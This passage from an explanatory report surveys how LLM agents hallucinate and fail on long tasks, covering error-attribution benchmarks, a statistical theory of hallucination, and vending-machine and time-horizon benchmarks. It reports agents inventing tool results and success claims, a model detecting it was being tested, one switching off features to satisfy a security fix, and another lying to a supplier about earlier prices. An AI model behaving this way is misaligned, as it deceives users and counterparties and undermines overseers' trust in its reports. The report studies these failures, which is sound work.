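| Retrieval | 82 | The agent trusts a search snippet which wrongly says that Sweden won no bronze medals at the 1956 Summer Olympics | 45.1 |
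| Reasoning | 118 | The agent calculates the right decimal but turns it into the wrong fraction | 64.4 |
| Human interaction | 73 | The user wrongly says that a bird is a king penguin, and the agent accepts it | 61.6 |
| Tool use | 103 | The agent calls a function that releases a brake pedal, which was not in its plan | 19.4 |

Liu and colleagues balanced the categories on purpose, so the counts don't show which kind is most common.

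In the planning example, the agent had to find the academic publisher of a paper. It understood the question, but in step 1 it guessed "Elsevier" and wrote that into its plan. The plan stayed in the prompt and skewed later searches. None of the results confirmed the guess, and a search for the *Journal of Mathematical Semantics* turned up no publisher, but the agent still answered "Elsevier" in step 4.

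When the researchers gave this trajectory to Qwen3-32B, the model picked step 4 as the source of the error. They marked this wrong because the guess had entered at step 1. But Qwen's answer has some merit, because a guess in a plan does no harm if the agent checks it and drops it when it finds no evidence. If the agent had admitted in step 4 that it had found nothing, it would still not have named the right publisher, as the benchmark's definition requires, but it would not have told the user anything false. For a developer who wants to prevent false answers, the last step where the agent could have stopped may matter as much as the step where the error began.

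Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall and found the responsible step in 41.1% of cases, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. On tool use, the five proprietary models averaged only 11.6%, probably because a reader can often spot a false claim about the Olympics from the text alone, but has to track the car's state to see that releasing the brake was a mistake. Showing the trajectory one step at a time raised GPT-5's overall accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7%, but used more than three times as many tokens.

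These results are for models from 2025, and most of the agents studied ran on the older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Newer models may not be much better at finding the decisive mistake in a failed run. In *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 found it in 45.2% of failed runs from a similar dataset.

### False steps in runs that succeed

A run counts as hallucinated in that benchmark only if its final result is wrong. This leaves out false steps in runs with correct final results, and other researchers have found many such steps.

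*StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 runs by coding agents for hallucinated tool calls, which are based on false assumptions about the software environment. Such calls appeared in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones. Among runs with at least one such call, failed runs averaged 5.3 and successful runs 3.1. Task difficulty could confound this comparison, because a hard task might cause both hallucinated calls and failure. However, the pattern also held for tasks on which some runs succeeded and others failed.

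In many of the successful runs, the agent recovered from its false calls, probably because software tasks tend to give quick feedback. An agent that tries to open a file that doesn't exist gets an error message and can look for the right one. A grocery website gives no such error when an agent orders eggs by mistake.

*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and architecture on 3,414 problems in Chinese law. A language model checked each run for 27 types of error, from invented statutes to misread search results. The best combination, Gemini 3.1 Pro in a ReAct loop, made at least one such error in 89.0% of its runs. On questions with a fixed answer, an average of 68% of the runs that reached the correct answer still contained an error about the law.

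Where questions had fixed answers, Zhou and colleagues kept only those that six other models had failed on all four attempts, so their results do not show that nine in ten of a lawyer's ordinary queries go wrong. They also counted a broad range of errors, including leaving out an exception to a rule and drawing a conclusion too early, which many people would call mistakes rather than hallucinations.

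The comparison between architectures is more informative because all the architectures used the same legal search tools. The table shows the percentage of GPT-5.4's runs that contained each type of error.

| Architecture | Errors about the law | Errors in planning, memory or tool use |
|---|---|---|
| LawThinker, designed for legal research | 90.0 | 46.2 |
| ReAct | 90.3 | 60.1 |
| Plan-and-Execute | 90.5 | 66.6 |

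A better setup of the same model removed many of the errors in how the agent worked but barely changed how often it got the law wrong.

### Why models produce false statements

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025; a version appeared in *Nature* in 2026) gives a statistical explanation of hallucinations. It begins with the base model, which has learned to imitate a large body of text during pretraining but has not yet been trained to be a helpful assistant.

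Their central idea is that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Divide all plausible statements into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. Now imagine a test in which half the items come from the training text, which we assume contains no errors, and the other half are errors chosen at random. Any base model can take this test if we treat it as accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Let err be the share of errors in the text that the model generates, and err<sub>test</sub> the share of test items that it gets wrong. Then

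err ≥ 2 × err<sub>test</sub> − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here δ measures poor calibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their frequency in the training text.

The model can fail the test in two ways. If it accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/|*E*|, so it will sometimes generate it. If it rejects a valid statement, it gives too little probability to true text, and when there are far more errors than valid statements, most of the missing probability goes to errors. The factor of 2 comes from valid statements and errors each making up half the test.

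For example, suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects them all. Rejecting the 364 wrong dates is correct, but the right date makes up half the test, so err<sub>test</sub> is 0.5. The model accepts nothing, so δ is 0, and the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

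How often a base model will face a question whose answer it has never seen depends on how many facts are missing from its training text. A simple way to estimate this goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one of their species recorded, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the share of training facts that appear exactly once indicates how often the model will face such a question.

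For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues prove that with a probability of at least 99%

err ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the share that appear once, and *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. If 20% of 100 million birthday examples appear once, a well-calibrated base model will be wrong at least 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 18% of the time. With only a million examples, the formula guarantees just 8%, because the correction for sample size is larger.

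Ordinary pretraining pushes δ toward zero. If δ were large, the model could fit its training text better just by scaling the probabilities of the accepted statements up or down. So a base model that imitates its training text well will invent some birthdays, even if every birthday in the text is correct.

### What the theorem leaves open

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program with a calculator and a database of answers, which says "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. The theorem allows this because the program's output looks nothing like ordinary text, which makes δ large. Agents generally run on models that have had further training, can decline to answer and can look things up, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate for them.

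The result about rare facts also doesn't explain the error about the eggs, because the agent had a photo of Smith's shopping list. When a model contradicts its own prompt, the more likely explanation is that it handles that kind of task badly. For example, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found one. Better models or more reasoning may therefore reduce this kind of error, but reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as a stranger's birthday.

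### Scoring rules that reward guessing

After pretraining, developers could in principle train a model to admit when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". On one of the nine, a software repair test called SWE-bench, an agent that reports that it couldn't find the bug gets the same score as one that submits a broken repair.

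Under such a rule, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, while "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing therefore scores higher on average, even when the chance of being right is 1 in 365.

The researchers suggest choosing a confidence level *t*, stating it in the question, and taking off *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still scores 1 and "I don't know" still scores 0. The expected score of a guess is then

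*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. The table shows the expected score of a guess at different levels of confidence. (The preprint prints a penalty of 2 points for *t* = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | *t* = 0.5 (lose 1) | *t* = 0.75 (lose 3) | *t* = 0.9 (lose 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
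| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it only shows which strategy gets the best score. Measuring how much of the guessing by real models comes from developers' pursuit of these scores would require training the same model under both rules and comparing the results.

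A stated confidence threshold is useful for agents because some of their mistakes do much more harm than others. A person might accept a threshold of *t* = 0.5 for adding an item to a basket, since the item is easy to remove, but want a much higher one for a payment or a prescription. The threshold works only if the model's confidence matches how often it is right.

### What newer models have changed

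Developers' own tests suggest that hallucination rates are falling from one model to the next, as they should if training can teach a model to decline. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarizes the system card (the report that a developer publishes alongside a model) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The summary covers prompts that call for something the model can't do, such as using a tool it doesn't have. Mythos Preview avoided hallucinating on 84.8% of these prompts, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Earlier models often made up both a tool call and its result, while Mythos Preview tended to state that it lacked the tool and offer an alternative.

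Accounts of other system cards also report improvement in newer models. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports a dishonest-summary rate of 4.6% on a test of code summaries, down from 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5 as markedly better on hallucination than Sonnet 4.6.

Improvements this large are good evidence that inventing tool results is not a permanent feature of language models, but we can't tell from them which part of the training made the difference. A good deal of hallucination also remains, since Mythos Preview still failed on about 15% of the prompts that called for something it couldn't do.

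Purpose-built tests may miss problems that show up in daily work. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 886 real sessions in which its staff used Claude Mythos 5. The review found six recurring patterns of failure, with examples that include skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. We can't infer from the number of sessions how often these failures happened.

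Outsiders also have trouble interpreting some of the published scores. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave the highest score the model achieved at any level of effort, so a user who runs it at a lower effort setting may see more errors than a reader of the announcement would expect. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complain that the system card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

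### What retrieval removes

Retrieval directly addresses the birthday problem, because the model no longer needs to have learned the fact, but some errors remain. In 2025 OpenAI measured its models' accuracy on real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing turned on. It found that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong, compared with 12.7% for the older o3. Both models could search the web, so the gap must come from something else, most likely how well they used what they found.

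The runs that Liu and colleagues annotated show two ways a search can fail to help. The agent that answered the question about Sweden searched but relied on a misleading snippet when it should have checked the official medal table. The agent that guessed "Elsevier" also searched, found no support, and kept its guess. Kalai and colleagues warn about the second case in particular, because under right-or-wrong scoring, an agent whose search finds nothing still scores better by guessing than by admitting that it found nothing.

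### When a tool fails without an error message

An agent can also misreport what a tool returned. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions that only a tool could answer, such as the balance of an imaginary bank account. The model, usually Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to call the tool, which always returned something useless. The researchers counted a response as dishonest if it stated a value that the tool's reply could not support, or declined to answer but gave a false reason.

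Across 688 questions, 14.1% of responses were dishonest. Nearly all of these stated an unsupported value. The rate depended heavily on what the tool sent back:

| Tool's reply | Dishonest responses (%) |
|---|---|
| The word "REDACTED" in place of the value | 45.3 |
| Unreadable characters in place of the value | 23.3 |
| Outdated or unavailable value | 18.6 |
| Data without the relevant field | 14.0 |
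| No data | 8.1 |
| Reply cut off before the value | 3.5 |
| Explicit error or time-out | 0.0 |

The first six replies had the status "ok". So if a restaurant's website returned an explicit error, this model would probably report that the booking had failed. The greater danger is a page that loads normally but contains no confirmation number.

Sethi and colleagues removed most of the problem with a small change to the prompt, which required the model to begin each answer with a line giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED. The dishonesty rate fell to 0.87%, with 92 answers getting better and one getting worse. Telling the model to check the tool's reply, without giving it a status to report, helped less and left rates of 4.5% to 6.5%. Adding the status line also worked in the standard prompts of three widely used agent frameworks. In CrewAI, for example, it cut the rate from 28.3% to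 6.1%.

The researchers conclude that the model needs a named alternative to answering. This fits the argument about scoring, because the status line gives the model a proper place in its answer to say "I don't know". But the new instruction also listed the kinds of reply that count as failures, including redacted values, empty results and unreadable text. The test used much the same failures, so the list itself may explain part of the result.

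Every tool call in the experiment failed, so the results also don't show how often the status line would lead a model to reject good data. Sethi and colleagues suggest another remedy, which they did not test. The surrounding program would detect unusable replies and turn them into explicit errors before the model sees them. This should work for an empty field or a redacted value, but neither this remedy nor the status line would help if a tool returned a believable but wrong balance.

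### When the checker shares the error

Many multi-agent systems use a second agent to check the work of the first. How much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its claims wrong and a checker catches 80% of wrong claims. If their errors are independent, 2% of all claims will be wrong and slip through. But if the checker has learned the same falsehood for half of the wrong claims, it approves all of those (5% of all claims) and misses a fifth of the rest (1%), so 6% slip through.

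A checker can catch some errors even if it runs on the same model. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) reports that a model may get a fact wrong midway through a long chain of reasoning, yet answer correctly when asked about it separately. The earlier text seems to mislead the model and could mislead a checker too, so it may be better to give the checker just the claim rather than the whole trajectory.

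Asking a model the same question several times and comparing the answers can also expose a guess. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates, all wrong. This method doesn't work for popular misconceptions, which a model may have learned from its training text and will repeat consistently.

Checkers that only reread a trajectory perform poorly on difficult cases. GPT-5, the best of the 13 models that Liu and colleagues tested, correctly judged whether a run had hallucinated 70.6% of the time. Labelling every run as hallucinated would have been right 63.9% of the time. This comparison slightly understates GPT-5's ability, because the researchers had removed all the runs on which four models, including GPT-5, fully agreed. Sethi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Laksh Advani in which no automated judge scored above 0.65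 at detecting agents' false claims of success, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

A checker has a better chance of catching a false statement if it can consult something the first agent didn't write. It might run the repaired software, look up the reservation on the booking site, or open the official medal table. For the groceries, it could check the photo of the list, though a checker with the same trouble reading handwriting might also see eggs that aren't on it.

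The user often makes the final check. In its message to Smith, the agent referred to "the cart you checked out", so he may have approved the eggs himself. One item is easy to miss in a long basket. If the agent had been required to show each item next to the line of the list it came from, Smith could have seen that the eggs had no matching line.

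## Long tasks: how small error rates and earlier mistakes add up

An agent can fill a grocery basket in a few dozen steps but may need thousands to rebuild a program or run a shop, and it can make a mistake at any step. The 2025 review lists weak planning over long tasks among the flaws of single agents, and attributes it to each model call starting from the prompt alone. But even an agent with perfect memory would struggle with long tasks if it made occasional mistakes and never corrected them.

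### The arithmetic of many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing *n* steps is then *p<sup>n</sup>*. At 99% per step, that is 90% for 10 steps and 37% for 100. The number of steps at which the chance of success falls to *s* is

*H<sub>s</sub>* = ln *s* / ln *p*

For *p* = 0.99 and *s* = 0.5, this gives 0.693/0.01005, or 69 steps.

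| Success per step | Steps until the chance of success falls to 80% | Steps until it falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 7 |
| 99% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.5% | 45 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 223 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 2,231 | 6,931 |

In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun used similar assumptions in a talk that included a slide called "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (Autoregressive models produce text one token after another.) *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. A rise in per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% would hardly show on a test of short questions, but it doubles the length of task the agent can finish half the time. Task lengths can therefore keep doubling even as the gains on each step shrink.

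Real tasks depart from these assumptions, sometimes in ways that help the agent. An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine in ten of its errors has an effective error rate of 0.1%, so its chance of success falls to 50% at 693 steps instead of 69. Steps also differ in difficulty. If a task has 99 trivial steps and one that the agent gets right half the time, the agent's chance of success is 50%, and adding another hundred trivial steps wouldn't change that.

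Errors can also depend on each other. If one misreading causes ten errors in a single run and the other runs have none, more runs succeed than the formula predicts. But if each mistake makes the next more likely, an agent may never recover from its first mistake.

### Carrying out a ready-made plan

An agent can fail a long task by choosing the wrong steps (a planning failure) or by carrying out the right steps badly (an execution failure). Most tests mix the two. Sinha and colleagues isolated execution with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge.

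The prompt contains a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the model receives *apple* (12), *table* (−40) and *river* (7) in that order, the correct totals are 12, −28 and −21.

A model that writes −27 on the second turn fails the whole task, which allows no mistakes. But if it then writes −20, the third turn counts as correct, because the model added 7 to its own previous total. A fall in accuracy on later turns therefore means the model is making new mistakes, not just carrying an old one forward.

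The researchers tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters (numerical weights), and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

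Larger models lasted longer, which is surprising because most of the small ones showed on the first turn that they could do what the task requires. Sinha and colleagues suggest that large models may contain redundant circuits that cancel out errors. They tried to imitate this by taking a majority vote among several answers from one model, but it helped only slightly.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

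Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. This could have happened because the prompt was getting longer or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the two explanations, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy on turn 100.

When the history contained no errors, the smaller models still did worse on turn 100 than on turn 1, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were close to perfect under this condition. But accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, even in the largest models. Because the researchers set the error rate themselves, a confounder such as a run of difficult sums can't explain this drop.

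Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. A likely cause is that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the most probable way, and the most probable continuation of a list of wrong totals is another wrong total. The same tendency is useful when the prompt contains good examples.

Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were about as accurate on turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Their training rewarded success instead of likely continuations, which may have weakened the tendency to make more errors after earlier ones. The program also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn may have been closer to a fresh start. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the tendency, which suggests that training made the difference, though the experiment can't confirm this.

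The researchers also tried showing Gemma3 12B only the most recent turns, which let it continue for longer without changing the model itself. This works for a running sum because the latest total contains everything the model needs. On other tasks, trimming the history carries the same risk as compaction, so a developer has to remove the mistakes while keeping the facts the model still needs.

The other remedy was to instruct the models to recheck the previous total before adding the next number. This helped the Gemma3 models in the early turns, but the extra text filled the context window sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The same model has to do the rechecking, and the Qwen3 reasoning models hardly benefited because they often made arithmetic errors while checking.

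In a further test, Sinha and colleagues gave the models many words at once, asked for a single total, and looked for the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the compounding formula held exactly, GPT-5's result would imply one error in about 10,000 steps. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are a better guide to the size of the effect than to current limits.

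Keeping a running sum is unlike most office work, so the researchers also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic settings by reading annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (general assistance), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based game) resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are loose because they include agents that kept repeating a useless search, which might happen simply because the model couldn't generate a better alternative.

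### A vending machine that has to make money

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested agents on a long task that, unlike the dictionary task, required planning, though each part of it was easy. The agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, finds wholesalers through web search, orders by email and sets prices. A subagent stocks the machine and collects the cash. Another model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates sales from the price, weather, season and day of the week.

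A run could last 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens. The model's context held only the latest 30,000 tokens, so the agent had to keep notes in files to retain details such as a supplier's address. The score was the agent's net worth at the end, including unsold goods.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, while a person who played once for five hours finished with $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476 and no sales. Every model had at least one run that went badly wrong.

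Many of these runs failed because of the same small misunderstanding. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had arrived. It told the subagent to stock the machine, and the subagent reported an error because the delivery was due later in the day. The agent only had to wait or check the inventory again that evening.

In Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent instead announced that the business was closing. When the $2 fee still came out of its account the next day, it wrote to the FBI to report a financial cybercrime. It kept receiving automatic messages to continue its mission, and replied that there was no longer a business to run.

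An agent running on Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It then wrote to the supplier every day and shortened its deadline for legal action from 30 days to one second.

Recovery was rare but possible. After hundreds of useless messages, Gemini 2.0 Flash produced a reply stating that the delivery email was dated later than the failed attempt to stock the machine. The agent tried again and made some sales.

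Backlund and Petersson found little evidence that limited memory caused these failures. Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its 30,000-token context window filled. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini did worse with a window of 60,000 tokens than with one of 10,000. Nine models are too few to rule out a link, but a longer memory was not enough to fix the problem.

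Self-conditioning would fit these runs fairly well, since the false belief and the agent's angry emails about it stayed in the prompt. But nobody edited the history to see whether the agent would recover, so the runs may show only that the models misjudged the situation and kept misjudging it.

### Vending machines in 2026

*Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs' successor to its original benchmark, simulates a year and scores agents only on their bank balance. Conditions are harsher than in the first version. Suppliers may overcharge, swap the goods or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers demand refunds. The agents also get better tools for notes and reminders. A run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

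Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these average balances:

| Model | Final balance | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 11 |

Astra's leaderboard score has a margin of error of $1,074, about the size of its lead over Sol. Andon Labs reports that the best models use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and differ from the rest in how well they find low prices. The typical failure in 2025 was losing track of the task halfway through, but this no longer limits the leading models.

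Agents still earn much less than they could. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year, roughly four times Astra's balance. Andon Labs calculated this figure without testing a human player, so the true gap between people and agents may be smaller.

A newer model can also do worse. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth. The model correctly concluded that it was in a test and recalled details from the original paper, such as the sales formula. When a supplier went out of business, it suspected a trap. It also placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. Its score is a poor guide to how it would run an actual shop, because it may behave differently when a supplier's bankruptcy is real.

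### How long a task agents can finish

The research organisation METR measures agents by the length of task they can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Each agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate changes with the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent takes. Agents are usually several times faster than the people.

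Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took the following figures from METR's data file in October 2026. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

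The upper end of the range for Opus 4.6 is more than eleven times the lower end. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it is running out of them. Most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

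Even with such wide error bars, these figures refute the review's claim for well-specified software work. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They could not do this if they regularly lost track of their goal or endlessly repeated the same query, as the review predicted. The models still start each call from the prompt alone, so that can't be the obstacle the review described, at least when a program supplies the history and the model has learned to use it.

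The 80% horizons are a more sober measure. Someone who wants an agent to succeed four times out of five should give Opus 4.6 tasks of about an hour, not a day and a half. (Whether an agent that succeeds once will succeed again on the same task is a separate matter.)

### Is the risk of failure constant?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the compounding formula to METR's data. He replaced steps with minutes of human working time and assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute, known in survival analysis as a constant hazard rate. Under this assumption, each agent has a half-life, the increase in task length that halves its success rate. If an agent's 50% horizon is 12 hours, it should complete 25% of 24-hour tasks and 12.5% of 36-hour tasks.

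Ord has since changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible formula called the Weibull distribution:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(λ*t*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

Here *S*(*t*) is the chance of completing a task of length *t*, and λ sets the overall risk. If *k* is 1, the hazard is constant, and if *k* is below 1, it falls as tasks get longer. Hamilton estimated a *k* of about 0.6 for most models and about 0.37 for people. A formula with this extra parameter will always fit at least as well as the constant-hazard formula, but *k* was significantly below 1 for every model, which persuaded Ord.

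The table shows the success rates that each value of *k* implies for agents or people with the same 50% horizon.

| Length of task | Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | Typical model (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Half | 71% | 63% | 58% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

METR's more recent figures fit the revised account better. Under a constant hazard, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6, that would put the 80% horizon at about 234 minutes. With a *k* of 0.6 it should be 109 minutes, and METR's figure is 70. For Opus 4.5, a constant hazard gives 95 minutes, a *k* of 0.6 gives 44, and METR's figure is 49. The confidence intervals are too wide for any one model's figures to show which account is right.

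The average hazard can fall even if an agent does not become more reliable as it works. METR's curve compares tasks of different lengths and does not show when in a task the agent went wrong. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 5% risk of failure per hour and the other half a constant 50%. Of 100 tasks, 27.5 fail in the first hour. Most of those are the risky ones, so the remaining tasks are safer on average, and only 20.5% of them fail in the second hour.

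METR's breakdown suggests that this kind of mixture is common. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent running on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If failure came from a small random risk in each minute, almost all of these tasks should have had mixed results. Success must therefore have depended largely on the particular task, which the compounding formula ignores.

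This may also be why the hazard falls over time in METR's data, while the accuracy of Sinha's models dropped from turn to turn. The models that added up numbers without reasoning did the same thing every turn and received no feedback, whereas software agents can often recover from their errors.

The choice of formula greatly affects estimates for work that demands very high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 99% horizon is about 10 minutes if the hazard is constant, but less than 40 seconds if *k* is 0.6. METR's type of curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord reports that their estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of 20. He concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizons of current agents with any confidence.

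### Where long tasks still go wrong

METR's tasks have clear instructions, and a program can score the result. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. A patch can pass every test and still need hours of repair before a colleague would accept it.

Long tasks go wrong partly because a short instruction leaves out much of what the user wants. Willison (2026) relays an account of a team that asked GPT-6 Astra to apply the fixes from a security review. The agent secured the insecure features by turning them off, marking each one to be turned on again once the fixes were done, and nothing in the product worked afterwards. This is a single anecdote, but a longer memory or a lower error rate would not prevent this kind of failure, since each step may have gone as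 the agent intended.

Vending-Bench 2 has a similar gap in its goal, because the prompt tells the agent that only its bank balance counts. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts. Andon Labs also found that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not been charged for. Both would count as good business under that goal, and an owner might not find out for months.

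Agents also get most of the way through a task and then fail to finish it. In November 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 40% of the 30 programming tasks on Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026), with a range of 24% to 56%. But its average run got 81% of the way to a complete solution. In September, GPT-6 Astra had solved 28%, and its average run got 82% of the way. This is less serious when a programmer takes over, because she can complete a mostly finished solution if someone tells her which part is missing.

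Long tasks outside software have fewer ready-made checks. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents thought up and ran 15 real businesses, and all 15 lost money. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, mainly because it spent so little. The Claude businesses made 11 sales but lost an average of $203.

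These results are weaker evidence than they look, because few people could start a company and make a profit within three days, and there was no human group for comparison. The results do show how little feedback an agent gets after choosing a bad idea. A website that nobody wants gets no visitors, and after three days it is hard to tell a bad idea from a slow start.

### When nobody can undo the mistake

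The harm an error does depends on how late someone notices it and whether it can be undone. If a programmer finds on Friday that an agent misread a requirement on Monday, she can go back to Monday's version and lose a week of cheap computer time, but a shop can't restore an earlier state like this. *AutoVend* (2026), another benchmark of vending agents, points out that a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long after the seller makes them. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the instructions in Vending-Bench 2 warn agents that payments are irreversible, so an agent can't recover money it sends to a dishonest supplier.

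This changes which time horizon matters. If failures are harmless and easy to detect, a 50% chance of success is good enough, because the user can rerun the agent and will need two attempts on average. A commenter on *METR time horizons*, a forum post about the growth in these figures, gives the contrasting example of an AI that moves a big ship. Even a harmless failure would be expensive there, because each attempt requires a voyage.

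Suppose each success is worth *V* and each failure costs *L*. Handing over the task pays only if the chance of success is above *L*/(*V* + *L*). With *V* at $1,000 and *L* at $10,000, that is 91%. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, this limits tasks to 99 minutes if the hazard is constant, or 26 minutes if *k* is 0.6. Both limits assume a fixed *L*, but *L* keeps growing if a failure stays hidden while the agent carries on.

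Developers can reduce the loss by having the agent recheck the facts, or ask a person, right before any step it can't undo. In the Haiku run, the agent kept repeating in its emails that the supplier had cheated it, but rechecking the inventory would have shown that the goods had arrived.

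## A million steps without an error: what splitting and voting can fix

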